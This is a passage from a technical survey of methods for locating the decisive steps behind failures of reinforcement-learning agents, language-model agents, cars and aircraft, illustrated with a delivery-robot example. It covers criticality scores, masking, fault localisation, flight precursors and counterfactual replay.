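True criticality takes too long to estimate while a system is operating, so Grushin and colleagues pair it with a *proxy criticality*, a score that a program can calculate almost instantly. For agents trained with APE-X, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, the proxy is the highest action value minus the lowest. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities, it is the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities.

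A *safety margin* converts these scores into a number of actions. It is the largest number of random actions for which the expected loss stays within a user-set tolerance, both for that number and for every smaller one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the careful robot has a margin of 1 at the junction, because the expected loss is 0.05 for one random action and 0.15 for two. On the ramp, its margin is 0.

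During the slide, random steering commands don't make the outcome any worse, so the margin covers every remaining step even though the crash is certain. A large margin therefore means only that bad actions would do little further harm, not that the system is safe.

To estimate margins from the proxy, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each combination of game and agent. In each game they selected one step and measured its proxy score and its true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half the steps at random and the other half to cover the full range of proxy scores, because high scores are rare. They then discarded the 5% of steps with the highest scores, where the data were sparse.

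For each proxy score, they estimated the level below which 95% of the true criticality values fall. The estimated safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this level stays within the tolerance. Collecting the data took about a week on one desktop computer, but looking up a margin afterwards requires no simulation.

Grushin and colleagues tested their estimated levels on held-out steps. Between 93% and 100% of the true values fell below these levels, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. These percentages combine all proxy scores. For any single score, they roughly calculated that the coverage could be off by 8 to 10 percentage points, so it could be about 85% instead of 95%.

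### Pong and Beamrider

The experiments used two Atari games. The Pong agents were almost perfect, winning by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the agents played at an intermediate level.

Grushin and colleagues call the relationship between proxy and true criticality noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, many steps with the highest proxy scores had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, the A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations with middling scores.

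Safety margins are more robust because they use the 95% level instead of the average. If some critical steps have a low proxy score, the margin shrinks for every step with that score. This helps avoid missing dangerous steps, but if critical steps often have low scores, the margins become so small that safe steps look unsafe.

In some Pong situations, the APE-X agent did worse after 16 random actions than after 32. The random actions seemed to disrupt its later play, and it lost a second point after they had ended. An engineer who tests only a few values of *n* could miss such cases and overestimate the margin.

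Grushin and colleagues looked at 100 games of Beamrider to check whether the margins shrink before a real failure. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, the A3C agent's average margin was 9.2 actions over whole games and 2.5 actions one step before the agent's destruction. For the APE-X agent, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0.

They also report that the smallest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's. These percentages count losses in which the proxy score just before destruction was among the top 5% of all scores. If the proxy were useless, about 5% of losses would meet this condition, so it carries some information, but it missed more than half of the A3C agent's losses and more than three quarters of the APE-X agent's.

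Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of an agent's losses. They did not test this, since nobody intervened in the games. They also measured the score one step before the agent's destruction, when it may have been too late for any action to help. An analyst who reviewed the top 5% of steps in a log would see the final moments of about half of the A3C agent's losses, but the mistakes that led to those losses may have come earlier.

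### Methods that learn which steps matter

Other researchers train a separate model to find the important steps. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an agent's final reward from complete episodes, then examines how much each step influenced the prediction. The model builds on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar predictions for similar cases. Guo and colleagues designed its kernel, the function that defines which cases count as similar, for this task.

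Nobody has a list of the important steps in most games, so researchers test such methods by replacing the agent's actions at the highest-ranked steps and measuring how much worse it does. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) reproduces EDGE's results for Pong. Replacing the actions at the steps EDGE ranked highest lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 for RUDDER and 25 to 30 for three other methods.

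StateMask, which shares several authors with EDGE, learns where an agent's actions do *not* matter. A neural network called the mask looks at each state and decides whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a different one chosen at random. Training pushes the network to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the expected reward the same:

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

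where η is the expected total reward. Without a further condition, the network could satisfy this by never replacing anything, so Cheng and colleagues require it to replace a minimum share of the actions. A state is important if the network rarely replaces the action there. The method needs only the agent's observations and the ability to ask what it would do. It does not need the agent's value function.

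The absolute value in the formula matters when the agent performs badly. If a robot always drives fast on the ramp, replacing that action makes the robot safer and raises its reward. A mask that maximised reward would replace the action and mark the ramp as unimportant. StateMask counts any change in reward, so it would keep the action and mark the ramp as important. Cheng and colleagues tested both designs on poorly trained agents, and StateMask identified the important steps more accurately.

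However, StateMask could replace the robot's action on the ramp every time and wrongly rate speed as unimportant. The robot in the log drives fast half the time and slowly the other half. Reversing every choice of speed still gives half fast and half slow crossings, so the crash rate does not change. Cheng and colleagues mention a related limitation, that the good and bad effects of important states in the same run may cancel out.

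The StateMask paper tests its method in ten games. Masking changed the agent's reward by 5% on average and by 15% at most. In Pong, sabotaging the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest lowered the win rate by 85 points. EDGE's ranking lowered it by 63 points, and a score based on the gap between best and average values lowered it by 36. In the other games reported in detail, StateMask's lead over the next-best ranking was only 2 to 7 points. In Connect 4, the win rate fell by 35 points with StateMask and 33 with EDGE, a difference too small to separate the two given how much the results varied.

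Cheng and colleagues also used the rankings to repair agents, by replaying runs to the start of the most critical stretch and retraining the agent from there. In the four games they report in detail, win rates rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points, slightly more than with the other rankings. In a survey of 41 people, 71% preferred StateMask's explanation when the agent played well and 59% when it played less well, which is closer to what an analyst faces after a failure.

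*RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by using a standard learning algorithm and giving the mask network a bonus reward each time it replaces an action. In tests that included simulated driving and network defence, its explanations were about as accurate as StateMask's, and the mask network trained much faster. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the approach to groups of agents, which share information about masked states. Its abstract lists heavy computation and limited exploration among StateMask's weaknesses.

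Liu and colleagues' method, the Deep State Identifier, works on video and does not need a record of the actions. One network predicts the return of an episode from its frames. A second network gives every frame a weight between 0 and 1, and training holds it to three requirements:

- The highlighted frames must be enough to predict the return.
- The network must highlight as few frames as possible.
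- The remaining frames must be useless for predicting the return.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. Compared with the frames that people had marked as critical, the highlighted frames had an F1 score of 80%, a measure that accounts for both wrongly highlighted and missed frames. A version trained with only the first requirement gave high weights to every frame and still scored 69%, so the full method's advantage is smaller than 80% suggests. More convincingly, the network gave an average weight of 0.81 to frames around opening a door when the agent had the key and 0.67 when it did not. The agent cannot succeed without the key, so the network had learned how one event depended on another.

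In Pong, sabotage at the 30 frames the method ranked highest lowered the win rate by 78 points, or by 86 when the training videos came from several policies. But when a detector was trained on one policy and tested on others, the frames it chose lowered the win rate by only 31 to 40 points, whereas 30 random frames lowered it by 50 to 63. Training on several policies solved the problem in these tests. A detector trained on one version of a system may therefore not work after an update. The results for random frames also make a drop of 65 points, such as EDGE's, look less impressive, although the figures come from different experiments.

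A step can predict failure even when the action chosen there made no difference. The Deep State Identifier would probably highlight the robot's slide and not the junction, much like the explaining away described for RUDDER. StateMask, by contrast, could replace every action in the slide without changing the outcome. EDGE also relies on prediction, so the same caution applies to it.

Sabotage tests also have limitations. Grushin and colleagues point out that they penalise a method for ranking unimportant steps highly but tend not to penalise it for ranking critical steps low. The tests show where random actions would make a working agent fail, which is useful for finding vulnerabilities but does not establish which action caused a failure that has already happened.

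### Imminent collisions and boxed-in cars

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, argue that value gaps are a poor guide to danger. When a collision is imminent, every action leads to roughly the same outcome, so the gap is close to zero in the most dangerous states. The gap can also be large when nothing is wrong, as when a car is following another at a proper distance with a vehicle on each side. Keeping a constant speed is safe, but accelerating or changing lanes would cause a collision.

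How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted to guide adaptive stress testing towards runs with a lot of dangerous driving, and for that purpose both cases are errors. For an analyst looking for the decisive choice, a gap of zero before an unavoidable collision is correct. The boxed-in car is a false alarm only if the analyst takes its large gap for a mistake, since the car's shortfall was 0 if it kept its speed.

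In the alternative method, people label individual states from simulated runs as dangerous or not, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. Its inputs are the car's action, the actions of the surrounding vehicles, and the positions and speeds that the car observed. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. The prediction guides the search when uncertainty is low, but when it is high, the search relies more on a simple rule based on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

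Du and Driggs-Campbell tested this on a simulated three-lane highway, where the search controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car. They measured the share of time steps in each failed run that were unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules described earlier. Searching for large gaps between best and average values raised this share only slightly compared with the distance rule alone. With the learned labels, the median rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations, and the distribution also shifted upwards in the other. This increase in unsafe time steps is better evidence than the accompanying rise in states that people labelled as dangerous, because the search rewarded those states.

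Experts may disagree about which states are critical, so the labels depend on who does the labelling. An expert would also label every step of the robot's slide as dangerous, which is true but does not identify the choice that led to the slide. The labels can still narrow the search. If an expert marks the slide as the start of serious danger, the analyst can look for shortfalls in the steps before it, which include the turn and the choice of speed.

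## Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Value estimates and expert labels take work to obtain. An analyst can find suspicious steps with less work, using only a log of what happened in each run and whether the run failed. The analyst counts how often each event occurs in failed and in successful runs, and first examines the events that occur mostly in failed runs.

### Spectrum-based fault localisation

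Software engineers use such counts to find bugs. They run a program on many tests and record which statements each test executes. A statement that runs in most of the failed tests but in few of the successful ones is suspicious. This method, *spectrum-based fault localisation*, needs four counts for each statement:

- *ef*, the failed tests that executed it
- *nf*, the failed tests that did not execute it
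- *ep*, the successful tests that executed it
- *np*, the successful tests that did not execute it

A formula then turns the counts into a score. One of the best known is the Ochiai score:

Ochiai = ef / √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep))

A statement's score is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of failed tests that ran the statement, and the share of tests that ran it and failed, out of all tests that ran it. The score reaches 1 only if the statement runs in every failed test and in no successful one.

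For the delivery robot, runs replace tests and logged events replace statements. Driving fast, for example, scores 15/√(18 × 30) ≈ 0.65.

| Event | Failed runs with the event | Successful runs with the event | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fast on the ramp | 15 | 15 | 0.65 |
| Turn onto the short route | 18 | 42 | 0.55 |
| Leaving the depot | 18 | 82 | 0.42 |
| Slow on the ramp | 3 | 27 | 0.13 |
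| Long route | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The slide ranks first, although it consists of dead-end states in which the robot could do nothing. The score measures only how closely an event is associated with the failure. An event can score high because it causes the failure, because both have the same cause, or because it is the start of the failure itself. If the analyst removes the dead-end states, the choice of speed ranks first and the turn second. Leaving the depot scores 0.42 even though every run begins that way, so a moderate score means little on its own.

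The order also depends on the formula. Pouget and colleagues list three alternatives to Ochiai. One of them, Zoltar, heavily penalises any event that is missing from some of the failures. Three of the robot's crashes followed a slow crossing, so driving fast gets a Zoltar score of only 0.0005, while the turn gets 0.30. Another, Wong-II, subtracts *ep* from *ef*. It ranks driving fast well ahead of the turn, but gives the turn the same score as driving slowly. No formula is best for every program, so testers usually try several.

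### Replacing decisions with a default action

A log of ordinary runs may contain little variety, because a trained policy tends to do the same thing whenever it reaches a given state. Pouget and colleagues therefore run the policy in a simulator and, in some states, replace its action with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. When the agent first reaches a state during a run, it switches to the default with a fixed probability, 20% in most of the experiments, and it makes the same choice if it returns to that state later in the run. For a car, they suggest driving straight ahead as the default and counting a crash as a failure. The ranking would then show which of the car's decisions most influenced whether it crashed, compared with driving straight ahead.

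In the four counts, *e* now stands for runs that kept the policy's action in a state, and *n* for runs that took the default. With these counts, the printed Ochiai formula gives a high score to a state where keeping the policy's action was associated with failure. But Pouget and colleagues read a high score as a sign that the policy's decision was important for success. The paper does not mention that this reading requires swapping *e* and *n* in the formula.

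The robot's log shows the difference. Suppose the policy is to drive slowly on the ramp and the default is to drive fast, so the 60 crossings serve as test runs. Suppose also that the robot uses a default steering command in half of the 18 slides.

| State | Crashes with the policy's action | Crashes with the default | Score as printed | Score with *e* and *n* exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 3 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
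| Slide | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Exchanging the counts raises the score of the ramp, where the policy's decision prevented many crashes. The slide still scores higher because every run that reaches it fails. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the crash rates under the default and under the policy's decision within each state. Using the default raises the crash rate by 40 percentage points on the ramp and by 0 during the slide.

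To test their rankings, Pouget and colleagues built *pruned* policies, which keep the original policy's action in the highest-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should perform well while keeping few of the original decisions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, keeping the original action in 31% of the states was enough to recover 90% of the original reward, compared with 65% of the states under a random ranking. In Pong, it took 21% of the states, compared with 79% under a random ranking. These results suggest that the experiments used the counts in the intended direction, since a reversed ranking would have kept the least important decisions.

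The pruned policies reached the 90% mark in 17 of the 23 Atari games in the main results. They used the default in any state that had not come up during the ranking. In Boxing, about 75% of the states the agent visited were of this kind, and the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the original performance.

A small share of states can also cover most of a run. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough, but the agent spent 93% of its steps in them. In 13 of the 17 successful games, the pruned policy used the original policy for more than 80% of its steps. An analyst who read only the top-ranked states in those games would still read most of the log. The reported figures use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point, which gives the method an advantage over the random ranking.

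A weak policy can still get important decisions right. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one that they had stopped training early. The two agreed on about 64% of actions overall, but on 80% in the tenth of states ranked most important. The poor policy had already learned most of the important decisions and differed mainly in lower-ranked ones, so an analyst would have to look further down the ranking to explain its failures.

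Levin and Chockler (2024) argue in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* that a single state rarely matters much on its own. The robot's choice of speed, for example, arises only after it has turned onto the short route. Their method also uses the default in randomly chosen states. It collects the few states in which a successful run followed the policy, if that run mostly used the default. It also collects the few states in which a failed run used the default, if that run mostly followed the policy. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding quantities that vary together, then identifies groups of states that recur in these collections.

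In Bowling and Krull, the groups recovered more of the reward than the fault-localisation ranking did with the same number of states. Results in other games were mixed. In many, the groups beat either fault localisation or a simple ranking by how often the agent visits each state, but not both.

### Precursors in flight data

Aviation analysts look for *precursors*, events that tend to come before an incident, whether or not they cause it. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) describes an airline with 280 aircraft that operates about 1,000 flights a day and flags about 900 safety incidents, too many for experts to examine one by one. The records show which flights had an incident, but nobody has marked when those flights began to go wrong.

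An earlier method by Janakiraman and others, Automatic Discovery of Precursors in Time Series (ADOPT), uses inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a decision-maker's goals from recorded behaviour. ADOPT uses the flight labels to model how expert pilots make decisions, then uses that model to find precursors. The researchers applied it to losses of airspeed during take-off and to go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing.

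The 2017 study uses *multiple-instance learning* instead. It treats a flight as a bag of moments, where only the bag has a label. The usual assumption is that a flight with an incident contains at least one suspicious moment and a normal flight contains none. A neural network reads the flight in order and gives each moment *t* a probability pₜ, based on everything up to then. The score for the whole flight is the highest of these probabilities:

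ŷ = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

Training then adjusts the network to minimise

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where *y* is 1 for a flight with an incident and 0 for a normal one. For a normal flight, the network has to lower the probability of every moment. For a flight with an incident, it only has to raise one probability, and the label does not determine which.

Janakiraman applied the method to landings by one airline's Airbus A319 and A320 aircraft, including about 500 high-speed approaches. An approach counted as high-speed if the aircraft stayed too far above its target speed for about a nautical mile before and after it descended through 1,000 feet. The network received about 60 measurements for every quarter of a nautical mile, starting about 25 miles from the runway. Janakiraman left out airspeed and closely related measurements because they would have revealed which approaches were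 high-speed.

The network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on flights not used in training, compared with 0.83 for ADOPT. Janakiraman acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to ADOPT, which was not designed to classify whole flights. A version of the network that did not use earlier moments still reached 0.94, so most flights were easy to classify without knowing the order of events.

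These scores do not show that the network found the right moments. The records continue to touchdown, so the network could have labelled flights correctly by detecting the excess speed from other instruments as it happened. Likewise, a detector that responded only to the robot's slide would have an area of 1. Researchers would need flights in which experts had independently marked the precursors to test whether the network puts them in the right place.

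The study's best evidence for its precursors comes from a follow-up check. The network's probabilities often rose when the pilots were late in setting the flaps, the wing surfaces that help slow the aircraft. Janakiraman then found that by one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot point, pilots had moved the flaps to their final position in about 85% of normal flights but only 12% of high-speed ones.

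The difference is large, but Janakiraman says it is unclear whether the flap setting caused the high speed. In one high-speed flight, the speed reference and engine speed were both already too high about 10 miles from the runway. Both came down about three miles later, when the autopilot was on, but the aircraft was still fast when the pilots would normally have set the flaps. The high speed may therefore have caused the delay in setting them.

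Two normal flights that the network wrongly flagged show different kinds of error. In one, the speed reference and engine speed were too high but returned to normal in time. The network was wrong about the outcome but had detected a real deviation, which an airline might want to know about. In the other, the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal, so the network had treated late flaps, which often accompany high speed, as high speed itself.

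### Grouping states and finding failure rules

An analyst can compare runs only if they have events in common. The robot's log has only a few kinds of event, but a car's sensors may never produce exactly the same reading twice. *State abstraction* solves this by grouping similar states.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, group states by the agent's own action values. Their method, STARLA, divides each value by a bucket size *d* and rounds up. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if the result is the same for every action:

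⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for all *a*

On the robot's wet ramp, driving slowly has a value of −0.1 and driving fast has a value of −0.5. Dividing these by *d* = 0.2 and rounding up gives 0 and −2. A slightly more slippery ramp with values of −0.12 and −0.55 gives the same results, so the two ramps form one group. With *d* = 1, a dry ramp with values of −0.01 and −0.05 would join them, and the log would no longer show that the wet ramp was dangerous. Small buckets avoid this but leave many groups with too few runs to compare.

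Grouping by the agent's own values makes sense for testing how the agent perceives its situation, but it is riskier when that perception is itself the fault. If the robot mistakes a wet ramp for a dry one, it assigns the same values to both, so STARLA puts them in the same group.

STARLA then describes each run by a list of ones and zeros that records which groups of states occurred in it. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, uses the list to estimate the probability that the run contains a failure. The list does not record the order of the states, so a run in which a car leaves its lane and then brakes can have the same list as one in which it brakes first. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge this possible weakness and rely on their experiments to show whether it matters.

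A genetic algorithm uses this probability to search for failures in a simulator. It joins parts of different runs at states in the same group, changes individual actions and keeps the most promising results. It favours runs with a high estimated probability of failure, runs with a low reward and runs in which the agent's choice of action was uncertain. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on CartPole and MountainCar, where it found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of runs.

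They also use the results to extract *failure rules*, which describe the conditions under which an agent fails. These are easier to read than a ranking of thousands of states, but they have the same limitation. The rule "If the robot slides, it crashes" is correct in all 18 cases but doesn't help an engineer prevent the crashes. "If the robot drives fast on the ramp, it crashes" is correct only half the time and misses three crashes, but the engineer can change how fast the robot drives on the ramp.

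### Comparing runs of software agents

Several 2026 studies of language-model agents combine many runs into a map of states and transitions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) first reduces each message to an activity, such as searching, editing or executing code. Each state stands for the most recent activity. In the sequence search, edit, search, execute, both searches lead to the same state, so the map contains a loop between searching and editing. Each map has one state per activity plus a start state, which gave 7 to 43 states for twelve public datasets.

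The researchers build each map from failed and successful runs together, so nearly every run fits it, and fit is almost useless for distinguishing failures from successes. More useful signals include how often a run visits each state and how improbable its transitions are. A classifier using such measurements separated failed from successful runs with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.94 on one set of customer-service tasks. It reached 0.80 on runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software. But the map records only the type of activity, so an agent that edits the wrong file reaches the same state as one that edits the right file.

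Cho and colleagues also built a monitor to stop SWE-agent runs that are likely to fail. On average, it raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would score 0.914. If the tested runs failed at that overall rate, the monitor would also have stopped about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed. Cho and colleagues point out the problem with F1 and also report how well the measurements rank runs by risk. A quarter of the way through the runs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.66, which is better than chance but weak grounds for stopping a run.

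A prediction for the whole run doesn't show where it went wrong. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, look for this point by comparing a failed and a successful run of the same task. They define the *bifurcation point* as the last state that both runs share before they diverge. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites that record the exact state behind each page. The researchers distinguish three kinds of divergence:

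- In a wrong branch, the failed run takes a different action, and neither run is about to finish.
- In a delayed commit, the successful run takes the final action, such as placing an order, but the failed run carries on.
- In a premature commit, the failed run takes the final action too early.

In wrong branches, the most common first mistake for most agents was opening the wrong item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). When agents finished too early, they had most often skipped looking at an item or moving to another page. For the smaller models, the skipped action was a search in 10% to 16% of these cases. Developers can learn more from this kind of detail than from the overall success rate. For example, three of the smaller agents all succeeded in 34% to 37% of tasks, but one was better at finding the right item and another at completing the task after finding it.

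The bifurcation point depends on which successful run the analyst chooses. In one failed run, the robot took the short route, drove fast and crashed. Compared with any of the 40 runs on the long route, this run diverges at the junction, so the turn appears to be the mistake. Compared with one of the 27 successful slow crossings, it diverges on the ramp, which suggests that the speed was the mistake. In the 15 successful fast crossings, the robot made exactly the same choices as in the failed run, and the outcomes differed only by chance.

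In WebStep, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so chance does not cause this problem. Live websites change their content and may show different users different pages, so two runs may have no state in common after the first few steps. The problem can still arise in WebStep because the state includes what the agent has already seen. An agent that opens one unnecessary page may never return to exactly the same state as the successful run, although the detour did no harm.

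*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines runs to find the places where agents fail most often. It covers eight agents that operate three phone apps and three websites through the screen. Screens that serve the same purpose count as one state, even if they look different. On average, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures (95% confidence interval: 36.1% to 76.2%). A failure in this study is a single incorrect step, so the agent may still have completed the task.

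This concentration partly reflects how often agents visit each state. In three of the apps and websites, the most visited quarter of states accounted for about 52% of all interactions, so these states would collect many failures even if every step were equally difficult. The automatic method found only 7 to 17 states in each app or website, so 20% of the states is roughly one to three. To separate difficult states from busy ones, Zhang and colleagues calculate the success rate for each state. They do the same for each transition, because two agents can fail equally often in a state while having trouble with different actions there.

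They then gave the agents extra guidance in the states with low success rates, which raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points on average. Giving the same kind of guidance in every state lowered it by 3.2 points. However, the researchers had used some of the same runs to find the low-success states and to measure the improvement. When they used separate runs for each, the average gain fell to 1.88 points. Of 36 combinations of agent and task, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and three got worse.

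### Base rates and common causes

A warning sign can be common before failures and still be a poor predictor. In the flight study, the final flaps were late in 88% of high-speed approaches and 15% of normal ones. If 1% of approaches were high-speed, then out of 10,000 approaches, 88 of the 100 high-speed ones and 1,485 of the 9,900 normal ones would have late flaps. Only about 6% of the approaches with late flaps would be high-speed. In a dataset with equal numbers of high-speed and normal approaches, the figure would be 85%. Researchers often balance their data this way to train a model, so an analyst needs the failure rate in normal operation to interpret the model's warnings.

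A precursor can also be associated with failure without affecting it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approaches, 200 aircraft are already fast 10 miles from the runway, and half are still too fast at 1,000 feet. Of the other 800, 5% are too fast at 1,000 feet. Setting the flaps late makes no difference in either group, but pilots do so in 150 of the 200 fast arrivals and in 80 of the 800 others.

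| Speed 10 miles out | Too fast at 1,000 feet, late flaps | Too fast at 1,000 feet, flaps on time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75 of 150 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Normal | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All | 79 of 230 (34%) | 61 of 770 (8%) |

Across all the approaches, those with late flaps are about four times as likely to be too fast. The difference disappears when the analyst compares aircraft that arrived at similar speeds. This comparison works only if the log contains the arrival speed and the analyst knows to look at it. Otherwise, the analyst has to change the suspected action and replay the run to find out whether it matters.

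### Rare failures and incomplete archives

When there are few failures, some events will occur in all of them by coincidence. Suppose a log contains 10,000 kinds of event, each of which occurs in half of all runs and is unrelated to failure. If there are ten failed runs, the probability that a given event occurs in all ten is 1 in 1,024, so about ten irrelevant events will do so. With 18 failures, as in the robot's log, the expected number of such events falls to 0.04. An analyst can reduce the risk by checking a suspected precursor against failures that weren't used to find it, but holding those failures back leaves fewer for the original search.

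Zolfagharian and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems can't easily record unsafe states in operation, which is one reason STARLA uses a simulator. A search can supply many more failures than a log, but the frequency of each kind of failure in the results depends on the search, so it doesn't show how common that kind is in use. STARLA's model also learns partly from runs recorded while the agent was still in training. These runs contain more failures, but the finished agent would no longer produce some of them. To limit this, Zolfagharian and colleagues make later training runs more likely to be selected.

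The comparison is impossible if the archive keeps only crashes. With no successful runs, *ep* is always 0, and the Ochiai score is the square root of the share of crashes in which the event occurs. In the robot's 18 crashes, the score for turning onto the short route rises from 0.55 to 1.00, above the 0.91 for driving fast. Leaving the depot also scores 1.00. An archive of only successful runs is more useful, because some methods learn from successful runs alone and look for departures from them.

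Keeping a random sample of the successful runs solves most of the problem and takes little storage. If the robot's archive keeps all the crashes and one in three successful runs, it will contain about five successful fast crossings and nine slow ones. The crash rates will then appear to be 75% for fast driving (15 of 20) and 25% for slow driving (3 of 12). The analyst can recover the correct rates of 50% and 10% by counting each saved successful run three times.

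The analyst can compare the odds of a crash without knowing what share of successful runs the archive kept. In the sample, the odds are 15 to 5 for fast driving and 3 to 9 for slow driving, so the odds for fast driving are 9 times as high. The full log gives the same ratio, with odds of 15 to 15 and 3 to 27. Medical researchers rely on this property when they compare patients who have a rare disease with a sample of people without it.

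The sample of successful runs has to be random with respect to the events under study. If the archive keeps a successful run only when the robot braked hard, it may keep most of the fast crossings and few of the slow ones. Driving fast would then look safer than it is, and neither weighting every successful run equally nor comparing the odds would fix this.

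## Testing a suspected cause by changing an action and replaying the run

Counterfactual replay means re-running a logged episode from some step with one action changed. It can test more directly than a comparison of logged landing approaches whether setting the flaps late made an aircraft too fast. The comparison cannot show whether the late flaps caused the high speed or only accompanied it. Nobody can re-run a real flight, but engineers can return to the moment when the pilots should have set the flaps in a simulator and set them on time. They can run the same kind of test with a saved copy of a software agent.

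### How a replay works

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the system and its surroundings to their state just before the suspected action.
2. Replace that action with a specific alternative.
3. Let the run continue under a stated rule for the later actions, such as the system's usual policy.
4. Repeat this many times, because chance events will differ.
5. Replay the run equally often with the original action, and compare the two failure rates.

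The last step, replaying the original action, is needed because the engineer picked this run for its failure, so the log doesn't show how often that action fails. If the delivery robot returns to the ramp and drives fast again, it crashes only half the time. An engineer who replays the run once with the headlights on may see the parcel arrive and conclude that the headlights were the problem, even though the parcel arrives half the time with them off.

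With 100 replays at each speed, the robot would crash about 50 times when driving fast and 10 times when driving slowly, a difference of 40 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 51. With ten replays at each speed, the interval would be about 4 to 76. Detecting a small effect takes far more replays. The engineer needs about 2,000 of each action to distinguish a crash rate of 12% from one of 10%.

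### What a replay needs

The simulator has to respond to the new action as the world would. An engineer can partly check this by replaying the logged action in the simulator. If fast crossings end in a crash 20% of the time in the simulator and 50% of the time in the log, the simulator's figure for slow crossings is also doubtful. But a good match is evidence only about actions the system has already taken, and the new action may lead to states for which the engineer has no data.

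A saved state, or checkpoint, must include everything that affects what happens next. For a simulated robot, that includes its software's memory and timers as well as its position and speed. A physical robot can't be fully restored to an earlier state. Engineers can put it back on the ramp, but the water will have moved and the tyres will have warmed up.

Other road users also have to react to the change. If simulated traffic only repeats its recorded movements, a car that brakes earlier than it did in the log may be hit by a following driver who would have braked too. Engineers can also feed recorded sensor data to new software to see when it first detects a hazard, but once the software brakes, the recorded images no longer match what the car would see.

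The Tempe crash shows how much a replay can depend on such assumptions. Uber's system held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, so the pause is a suspected cause. The speeds in the NTSB's reconstruction imply that when the pause began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact at about 18 mph instead of 39. By this rough calculation, the pause made the collision much more severe but did not cause it.

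The calculation assumes that the brakes take full effect at once and that the woman stays in the car's path. Braking would also have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for her to walk roughly half a metre. She might have been clear of the car by then, or she might have stopped when she heard the brakes, and a log of the car's own data is not enough to determine what would have happened.

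### Would this run have failed?

Replaying the run with fresh chance events shows how often an action would fail. Driving slowly on the ramp would fail 10% of the time. An engineer choosing a repair needs this figure because chance events will differ in future runs.

An investigator may instead ask whether this particular run would still have failed if the action had been different. In a medical malpractice case, for example, a patient has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. Here, the investigator asks whether the robot would still have crashed if it had driven slowly and everything outside its control had been the same. The slide is some evidence that the ramp was unusually slippery that day, and if it was, a slow robot might have slid too.

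The crash rates limit the possible answers. Let F mean that the conditions make a fast robot crash and S that they make a slow robot crash. The log gives P(F) = 0.5 and P(S) = 0.1, and the investigator wants

P(S | F) = P(F and S) / P(F)

P(F and S) cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, 0.1. It also cannot fall below P(F) + P(S) − 1, but that is negative here, so the lower bound is 0. Dividing both bounds by 0.5 gives an answer between 0% and 20%.

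The table divides 100 equally likely sets of conditions in three ways. In each row, a fast robot crashes in 50 of the 100 sets and a slow robot crashes in 10.

| How the outcomes are linked | Both crash | Only fast crashes | Only slow crashes | Neither crashes | Slow crash rate where fast crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crashes only where fast does | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 20% |
| Unrelated | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
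| Slow crashes only where fast does not | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0% |

The first row fits a ramp that varies in slipperiness, since a surface too slippery for a slow robot is also too slippery for a fast one. The last row is stranger but possible, because a slow robot spends longer on the ramp and a gust of wind might catch it after a fast robot would have left.

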